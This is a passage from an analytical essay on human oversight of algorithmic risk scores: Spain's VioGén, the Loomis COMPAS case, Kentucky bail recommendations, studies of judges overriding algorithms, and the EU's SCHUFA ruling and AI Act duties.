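The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a review of 98 homicides found VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. Most women VioGén assesses receive one of those ratings, so the figure alone does not show that the system was wrong more than half the time.

Suppose that the 98 women came from a group of 100,000, and that the other 43 were all rated medium or higher. The table shows how the death rates would compare if low ratings were very common or only fairly common.

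| Share of all women rated negligible or low | Deaths per 100,000 women rated negligible or low | Deaths per 100,000 women rated medium or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 215 |
| 50% | 110 | 86 |

Of the 98 women killed, 55 had lower ratings, but what this shows about the ratings depends on how many of all the women assessed had lower ratings. If 80% did, women with higher ratings were killed about three times as often as the rest, so the ratings were useful. If 50% did, women with lower ratings were killed slightly more often, and the ratings would seem worthless as a guide to murder.

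Even the death rates would not measure accuracy well. Women with high risk ratings receive more protection, which should prevent some killings and make the ratings look less accurate than they were. VioGén also estimates the risk of another attack, which is much more common than murder. A fair test would have to follow women at every risk level, including those who were not attacked again.

Eticas, an organisation that studies the social impact of technology, produced another count from public records and interviews with survivors. It found that 71 women killed by partners or former partners between 2003 and 2021 had previously reported abuse to the police, and that those recorded in VioGén had been rated at negligible or medium risk. Some of these deaths came before VioGén began in 2007, so not all 71 can be counted as failures of the program. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads gender violence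 research at the interior ministry, dismissed the work because Eticas had not used VioGén's data. Eticas could not easily have used it, because it had offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit in 2018 and did not get approval.

These counts still matter because someone can check, for each death, whether the officer asked the right questions, whether the answers justified the rating and whether a higher rating would have changed what the police did.

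### Whether VioGén protects women

López-Ossorio told the BBC that the probability of further violence falls substantially once a woman has reported a man and is under police protection. That may well be true, but it concerns the effect of police protection, and VioGén is used to decide how much protection each woman gets. To show that the program helps, the ministry would need to compare its ratings with another way of allocating the same officers, such as the officers' own judgement or a simple checklist.

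No independent audit had made that comparison when the BBC reported on Lina's death, and the ministry had seldom given academics access to the data. Juan Jose Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said researchers had not systematically studied how the score influences police or courts. VioGén may still improve on unaided judgement. Even its critics agree that a standard response to gender violence makes sense, and a fixed list of questions should at least stop a tired officer from forgetting to ask about weapons.

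The ministry introduced an overhauled version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. The BBC reported after Lina's death that the "negligible" category would soon disappear. Removing the category stops officers and judges from reading that a woman who has just reported violence faces almost no risk. The change does not make the estimate more accurate, and it helps her only if the police do more for women rated low than they did for women rated negligible. It will also make older and newer death counts hard to compare, because more women will be rated low.

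### The judgment of 30 September 2020

In 2016, a woman reported her husband's violence to the Civil Guard, one of Spain's national police forces. VioGén rated her risk at the lowest level. A judge then refused her a protection order, and about a month later her husband killed her. Her family sought compensation from the interior ministry, which is responsible for the Civil Guard. On 30 September 2020, Spain's National High Court ordered the ministry to pay them €180,000.

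The claim rested on state liability, which under Spanish law lets people recover compensation for harm caused by the operation of a public service without proving that a particular official was negligent. The court found that the Civil Guard's service had failed. The officers had completed the formal steps, such as telling the woman about her rights, but what she told them warranted closer attention and more protection than she received.

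The husband remained responsible for the killing. The award was not based on the judge's refusal, because Spanish law has a separate procedure for claims of judicial error. The ministry could not use that refusal to avoid liability, because the police assessment was part of the information available to the judge.

The court treated VioGén's rating as part of the Civil Guard's own assessment, so the low score was evidence of what had gone wrong, and the ministry could not use it as an excuse. The court did not rule that VioGén was defective or that the police may not use it. This approach is sensible because the police helped design the tool, fill in its questionnaire and can overrule its rating. It also meant that the family did not have to prove which part of the questionnaire failed, which they could hardly have done without the ministry's data.

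The ruling gives the ministry a reason to want officers to question low scores, but it is a limited safeguard. Compensation came four years after the death, and only because the outcome was severe enough to prompt a lawsuit. A woman who is beaten again after a low rating may never learn that an officer could have raised the rating.

A British family would find such a claim harder. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman's former partner killed her after call handlers gave her emergency call a lower priority than it needed. The UK Supreme Court held that the police owed her no duty of care in negligence, although it let a human rights claim over her right to life go to trial. People affected by IPIC are more likely to use data protection law or judicial review, but for either they would need to find out that the tool played a part. The Home Office develops IPIC's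 rules itself, so it cannot blame an outside developer for them.

### What a 95% agreement rate means

A 2014 study found that Spanish officers accepted VioGén's rating 95% of the time, according to the BBC. Critics take this as a sign that the police have handed their decisions to an algorithm. The figure is old, and it combines cases in which the officer already agreed with cases in which the officer gave way. If *a* is the share of cases in which an officer would have chosen the same rating alone, and *b* is the chance of following the program in the others, then

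agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

Very different officers can produce the same rate.

| Would have chosen the same rating alone | Follows the program when they would have differed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |

An officer in the top row never gives way, while one in the bottom row nearly always does. Only *b* measures automation bias as Raji and Liu describe it, and that bias is harmful when the officer's own rating would have been better. The 95% also can't be compared with how often officers in the Kenyan clinics followed red alerts, because most of those cases started with a disagreement.

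Two features of VioGén could increase agreement between officers and its ratings even if officers do not defer to them. Officers answer the questions that produce the rating, so their own view of the danger may already influence it. They can also override the rating only by raising it, so an officer who thinks it is too high cannot record that disagreement.

To find *b*, the police could ask officers to write down their own rating for a random sample of women before the program shows its result. They would then protect each woman according to the higher of the two ratings, so that the study left nobody with less protection. The records would also need to show any answers the officer changed after seeing the rating, and what happened to women at every risk level. Without those outcomes, nobody could tell whether it was sensible for officers to defer to the program.

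The Home Office could measure the effect of unequal effort more directly by randomly assigning caseworkers to one of three screens: the present one, one that requires a short reason for either choice, and one that requires no reason. If caseworkers rejected more recommendations when both choices took equal effort, the present design was suppressing some rejections. Experienced officials who did not know which screen each caseworker had used could then review a sample of the decisions to judge whether the extra rejections were mostly right or whether caseworkers had begun to reject sound recommendations. The Home Office could also test caseworkers with deliberately false recommendations, as Neely proposes. This would be safe if someone removed them before they reached the main casework system, because accepting a recommendation in IPIC does not itself start the action.

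These results don't mean that agreeing and disagreeing must take equal effort in both systems. Wrongly accepting a recommendation in IPIC may start enforcement against someone who should have been left alone, so the Home Office has a good case for asking officials to give a reason before they accept one. In VioGén, the worse mistake is usually to leave a woman in danger with a low rating. Spanish police could require a written reason from an officer who confirms a low rating despite a recent threat or access to a weapon, and let officers raise any rating with one click. These changes would make that potentially fatal mistake harder to make, but only if the police had enough officers to protect the additional women.

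## Written warnings and recommendations in US criminal courts

US judges, like Spanish judges with VioGén ratings, decide for themselves how much weight to give defendants' risk scores. Authorities in two states have tried to influence that decision. Wisconsin's highest court ordered written warnings for a score that judges see at sentencing, and Kentucky's legislature attached a recommendation to a score that judges hear when they set bail. There is good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but much less reason to think that the warnings do.

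### Eric Loomis's challenge

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool developed by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, and shows each as a bar on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

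The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis argued on three grounds that using the assessment had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

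| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret | He could see the score, check the 21 answers about his record listed with it, and argue that other facts showed it was wrong |
| A score built on group data denied him an individual sentence | The judge weighed other factors too, and judges can disregard a score that does not fit the person |
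| COMPAS took his sex into account | This makes the scores more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex |

The answer about accuracy is the least convincing. Loomis could have corrected the report if it had listed 12 arrests when he had 11, but he could not find out how much each arrest added to his score.

The court limited what judges may do with COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give reasons besides COMPAS that independently support the sentence.

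These limits are hard to apply. A judge who concludes that an offender cannot live safely in the community will usually choose prison, so a score that contributes to that conclusion also contributes to the prison sentence. The other reasons may not be very independent of the score, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which judges consider anyway. The judge in Loomis's case treated the score as support for what Loomis's history already suggested, although the score partly reflected that history.

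### Five cautions

The court ordered that any presentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and give judges five cautions:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
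- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- COMPAS was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The written cautions are a post-hoc intervention ordered by a court. Unlike the yellow flags proposed in the UK for uncertain reoffending predictions, they are the same for every defendant, so they don't help a judge tell which scores are reliable.

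The warnings also contain no figures. Suppose a Black defendant scores 8. The caution about minority offenders gives the judge reason to suspect that the score is too high, but no way to know whether 7 or 4 would be more accurate. Discounting the score only for Black defendants would mean sentencing people partly by race, which due process forbids. Discounting every score would mean relying less on low scores too, which the court wants judges to use to keep suitable offenders out of prison.

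David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that judges know very little about how COMPAS assesses risk, including which population it uses for comparison. He thought showing them the bar charts misinformed them. The cautions tell judges about some of these gaps but don't fill them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the Wisconsin Supreme Court didn't understand COMPAS well either. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. A trial judge with a page of cautions is unlikely to understand it better. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. That would show whether a judge had thought about the score, but it wouldn't provide the missing information.

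The court cited no evidence that such cautions change sentences, and Loomis's own case is not encouraging. The report on him already included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, so the case cannot show whether the warning failed or the scores did not affect the sentence.

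Researchers could test the cautions by giving judges the same case files with either a high or a low score, and including the cautions in only half of the files. If the cautions work, the score should affect sentences less when judges have read the cautions. A third version could add figures, such as how often people in Wisconsin with a score of 8 reoffend.

### A recommendation without a new prediction

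Judges decide bail soon after arrest, often in minutes. They can require money bail, which the defendant has to post before leaving jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

From March 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers scored defendants from 0 to 24 with a checklist of 12 questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. The officer then phoned a judge and could say whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the exact score.

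That June, a state law known as HB463 began to recommend release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people rated high risk. Judges who departed from a recommendation had to give a reason, but it could be as short as "flight risk". The scoring did not change, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

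Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards the share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

Comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off is more precise, because those with scores of 13 and 14 pose almost the same risk but only those with 13 received the recommendation. Before the law, scoring 13 rather than 14 raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points, partly because the label changed from "high" to "moderate". After the law, the effect was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large compared with the 16% of defendants scoring 14 whom judges released without money bail.

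Some of that difference may have another cause. The law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that they already used it in about 80% of cases, so in the other 20% the label itself was new. If *L* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*

Albright calculates that *L* is at most about 8 points. The recommendation alone therefore raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40% for people near the cut-off. These estimates rely on less than three months of data from before the law.

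Another comparison avoids the problem of the label by looking at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. They were obviously low-risk, so the label "low" gave judges almost no new information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. This helps explain why a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Also, some defendants can pay bail, so dropping it does not change whether they are released. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. A uniform recommendation can increase disparities if judges follow it more readily for white defendants.

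### Lowering the cost of being wrong

Albright explains the change by the blame judges can face. A judge who releases someone without money bail looks wrong if that person commits a crime, but a judge who keeps someone in jail rarely looks wrong, because nobody can see what the person would have done outside.

Suppose a defendant released without money bail has a probability *p* of committing a crime or missing court, and the judge would then suffer blame that she values at *B*. Money bail has a probability *q* of keeping the defendant in jail, which she values as a cost of *J*. In Albright's model, she requires money bail when *pB* is greater than *qJ*, or

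*p* > *qJ* / *B*

If *q* is one half and *B* is five times *J*, she requires money bail from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, her cut-off rises to 20%. She then releases a defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct without money bail, although her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". She also cites a report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

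The Kentucky data are strong evidence that judges didn't merely learn more about risk, but weaker evidence that blame was the reason for their decisions. Judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's policy, or found it slightly easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright says only that the results are consistent with her explanation.

Elections provide a more direct test. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. An election makes a visible mistake more damaging to a judge without providing any new information about the defendant.

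### When judges overrule the algorithm

If fear of blame can distort judges' decisions, their overrides may be no better than the algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain.

They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. If only 13 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge chose less well than the algorithm. Her leniency does not count against her, because both release 80 people.

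Some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved outside it. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers measured how misconduct changed as judges released more of the people below a given score, then extended that trend to estimate the misconduct if a judge released all of them.

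Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges resembled the others in experience, demographics and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants. The main difference seems to have been how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic factors such as race.

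The weaker judges also used money bail more often and gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant was newly charged with serious violence, these judges became much more likely to detain other people with low scores. Fear of blame could explain this change, but Angelova and colleagues interpret it as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event.

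The study's measure of success depends partly on the police, because a new arrest counts as misconduct whether or not the person is guilty. The study also compares judges who see the algorithm's output with the algorithm alone, so it cannot show whether the same judges would do better or worse without that output.

### One judge, with and without a score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, made that comparison. The statistician Kosuke Imai and his colleagues gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, for a random half of first hearings. A formula combined the scores with local priorities and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a person leave without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months.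 The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Judge's decisions | Scores hidden (943 cases) | Scores shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Required cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Required cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Required cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both directions, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

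To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to compare the groups on two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. They could not directly observe which cash bail was unnecessary. But random assignment means that both groups contain about the same number of people who would behave if given a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people in one group and 610 in the other, the second group has about ten fewer cases of unnecessary cash bail. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number of errors in either.

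The researchers found no significant improvement. The formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. It also recommended cash bail unnecessarily more often for non-white arrestees than for white ones, a disparity the researchers did not find in the judge's decisions.

The Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Dane County's formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, well above the judge's rate. A strict cut-off produces many unnecessary cash bails even if the scores rank people well. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judges and the algorithm at equal release rates. The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good, which a trial with one judge cannot rule out.

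### How often the judge sees a score

The trial may also have misjudged what would happen if the judge saw a score in every case. The judge saw scores only in even-numbered cases, and may have given them less weight for the sake of consistency. In Raji and Liu's model of this behaviour, the chance that a judge who disagrees with a recommendation follows it anyway is

*b* + *a* × share of past cases with a score

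Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4. A judge who sees scores in half the cases defers to the recommendation in 40% of disagreements, and one who always sees them defers in 60%. If following every recommendation would raise the use of cash bail by 10 percentage points, a trial like Dane County's would find an increase of 4 points, while showing judges the scores in every case would produce an increase of 6.

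If judges instead give "high risk" labels less weight as the labels become more common, the trial would overstate the effect of full use. Participants in Noti and Chen's experiment were more likely to follow advice when they received it less often.

Imai and his colleagues had tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu point out that this test reordered the cases but kept the share with scores at one half, so it could not detect any effect of changing that share. When they applied their model to the trial's data with simulated judges, the estimated effect for non-white women changed by up to a factor of ten, depending on how they divided the scores among the judges. The simulation does not show how real judges behave. Testing that would require a trial with many judges, in which some see scores in every case, some in half and some in none.

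### Informing a judge or sheltering one

If a recommendation gives judges useful information, they should be able to release the same number of people with less misconduct among those released. If it mainly protects judges from blame, their decisions should move towards it without becoming more accurate. In Dane County and before elections, decisions moved towards the recommendations with little sign of better results. This is consistent with protection from blame, but the same pattern would appear if judges sincerely trusted unhelpful advice.

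Shielding judges from blame can be useful. In Kentucky, judges risked blame for releasing people, while defendants bore the harm of unnecessary detention. The legislature openly took on some of the blame by setting the threshold at 14 points, when a threshold of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Voters who think the threshold is too lenient know that the legislature is responsible for it.

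A recommendation to detain is more troubling, because it adds to the pressure already on judges to be strict. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later killed. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A judge who remembers that case has good reason to follow the next recommendation to detain, even if she thinks it is wrong. Whoever set the cut-off should then answer for the unnecessary detention it encourages, although the detained person usually won't see anyone but the judge.

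Loomis had even less to challenge, because Northpointe kept its method secret and the judge could say that the score had made no difference. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The judge's own account is almost the only evidence of which the judge did. Wisconsin could make that account easier to check by having judges record a provisional sentence before they read the COMPAS pages. If the final sentence were longer, the defendant could ask the judge to explain the difference.

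## When a score counts as the decision: the SCHUFA ruling and EU law

In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even when a bank makes the final choice about the loan. Before then, credit agencies in the EU could argue that the bank had made the decision, not the score. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis could similarly say that the COMPAS score had made no difference.

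The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to face decisions based entirely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The UK once shared these rules but now has its own.

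### One company had the score and another refused the loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely consumers are to pay what they owe. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22.

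In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 has three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was clear because SCHUFA's software produced the score. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. For this, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

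The court asked whether a person had helped produce the score, and considered the bank's behaviour only to judge how much the score affected OQ. A loan officer who signs every refusal therefore does not make the score less automated. The officer's involvement helps SCHUFA only if it weakens the link between low scores and refusals.

If the court had treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but it would not have had to explain the logic to her because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have made the decision, but lenders generally don't have the details of the calculation. Boardman, a privacy lawyer, notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as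 the lender.

Besides giving OQ a right to information, the ruling means that producing such a score is unlawful unless an exception applies. This is because the EU court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The Wiesbaden court could see only one possible exception for SCHUFA, a German law on the use of scores. It seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR, and the EU court left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

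### How the display can change the legal answer

The court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it. Suppose three banks buy the same scores from one agency. As a test, each bank shows its officers the scores of 100 low-scoring applicants and hides the scores of 100 similar applicants chosen at random.

| What the officer sees and does | Refused with the low score shown | Refused with the score hidden | Is the score a decision? |
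|---|---|---|---|
| Sees "below minimum" and seldom opens the file | 97 | 55 | Almost certainly |
| Sees the score with a yellow flag, checks the file and often lends | 62 | 55 | Probably not |
| Sees the score with its main reasons, checks the file and nearly always agrees | 96 | 93 | Open to dispute |

At the third bank, nearly every low score ends in a refusal, which matches the Wiesbaden court's finding. But its officers would have refused 93 of the 100 applicants anyway, so the bank could argue that the score changed very little. The judgment does not distinguish between a score that causes refusals and one that officers happen to agree with. It also requires the score to play "a determining role", a phrase the bank would rely on.

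A regulator could tell the first bank from the second by the share of low-scoring applicants each refuses, which most banks could calculate from their records. To tell the first from the third, the regulator would need to know what officers decide without the score. The most reliable way to find out is to hide the score from officers in randomly chosen cases. A bank unwilling to do that could compare applicants just above and just below its minimum score, as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky.

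A score that the bank withholds cannot influence the officer, so for that applicant it is probably not a decision. This would change if the bank's software had already used the score to send the application to a slower queue, or if officers took a missing score as a bad sign. Withholding some scores can also make the rest more likely to count as decisions. If a bank hides the scores closest to its minimum, officers see scores only in the clearest cases, where they are most likely to follow them. The judgment leaves open whether to assess reliance across all of a bank's decisions or for each applicant separately.

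A flag helps the agency only if officers act on it, and the experiments with uncertainty displays give little reason to expect that they will. An explanation does not make the score less automated either. Explanations often raise trust, so adding one could lead officers to follow low scores more often and bring the score under Article 22. A rule that officers must write a justification only when they lend against a low score could have the same effect. An explanation does have one clear legal benefit, which is that the bank would hold some of the information that only SCHUFA had in OQ's case and could pass it on to the applicant.

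The agency doesn't control any of these screens. Its score could count as a prohibited decision at the first bank and as ordinary information at the second, and the agency might not know which applies where. To find out, it would need each bank to report how it shows the scores to its officers and how often they lend despite a poor score.

The ruling is harder to apply to a bank that builds its own model. The court was worried about a gap in legal protection when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision, but a bank with its own model makes the decision and knows how the model works. A court might then ask only whether the loan officer took a real part in refusing the loan. Still, nothing in the court's broad reading of "decision" limits it to credit agencies.

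The test also gives banks an awkward incentive to override scores, even badly. The first bank could weaken the link between low scores and refusals by having its officers approve 30 of the 100 low-scoring applicants, and "draws strongly" does not require them to choose the right 30. If the officers overrode scores as poorly as most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, the bank could take the score outside Article 22 without making better decisions.

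### What a refused customer must be told

Once a score counts as a decision, the person it concerns can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating behind the refusal.

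An Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the second court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert thought the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that CK could check its answer.

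The EU court instead required the agency to explain in plain language "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much a change in the data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

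That kind of explanation is easy to understand, but Bordt and colleagues' work suggests that an agency would have many to choose from. The word "actually" rules out an invented account, but an agency could still choose a true one that is hard to contest. CK has some protection against this, because the court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the favourable result it sent her and the one behind the refusal.

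The agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. CK may never see the weights herself, but the authority or court can compare them with the explanation she received. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin court let him challenge his score, but no one examined Northpointe's method.

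These rights concern how the company calculated the result. An applicant might learn why the agency gave a low score without learning that the bank had displayed it in red or put a warning beside it.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers more of what happens between the score and the decision. It classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems used in recruitment, policing and migration. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

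| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the developer's instructions, give oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them |
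| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

The developer must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A bank could undermine these measures by hiding predictions or inflating the confidence figures. If it changes the system so much that the original assessment of compliance no longer holds, the Act treats the bank as the developer, with the developer's duties. Whether a new screen counts as such a change would depend on what the developer had planned for.

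Article 86 applies even when a person made the decision, as long as the decision was based on the system's output and significantly affected someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The second bank's applicant, whom an officer refused after seeing a flagged score, could therefore ask for an explanation even if the score was not a decision under Article 22. Since the bank has to explain the system's role, it should arguably mention the flag. An applicant whose score the bank withheld from the officer has a weaker claim, because the officer did not base the decision on the output.

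Credit agencies may also reopen the gap that the SCHUFA ruling closed. Article 86 gives a right against a deployer that takes a decision. If the agency runs the scoring system and the bank only receives the score, the bank could say it is not the deployer, and the agency could say it did not take the decision. A court could apply the reasoning from OQ's case and treat the score as the agency's decision, but the Act does not settle the point.

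Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement has been law since July 2026 (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. It also covers only the listed uses, so a patient whose doctor relied on an AI system that is high-risk because it is a medical device would have no right to an explanation under it.

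### Whether Article 22 is about to change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a separate package of changes to data protection law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Article 22 still had its original wording in early December 2026.

National governments dropped the Commission's change from their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, again describes Article 22 as a right. But it seems to keep one of the Commission's ideas, that a company may treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

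The change would help lenders that refuse loans automatically. At present, a customer can argue that automation is not necessary because a loan officer could have read the file. The customer would lose that argument but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The change might help credit agencies less, because they usually have no contract with the borrower.

For now, the SCHUFA ruling applies in full. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, which Cornelißen reports it expects to do in February 2027. A draft report from two of the Parliament's committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

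### Can overseers do what the law expects?

A decision can fall outside Article 22 if a person has a real part in making it, and Article 14 of the AI Act is based on the assumption that people can catch a system's errors if the developer gives them the means. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He added that such policies can make matters worse, because they give institutions a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and let them shift blame to the staff who use them. Before a public body uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review.

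An experiment by the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, provides some of the best evidence for Green's first point. Gaudeul and colleagues found that oversight by recruitment and banking professionals did not prevent discrimination against women. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override the AI. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers training and authority, but overseers with both may still put their employer's interests first.

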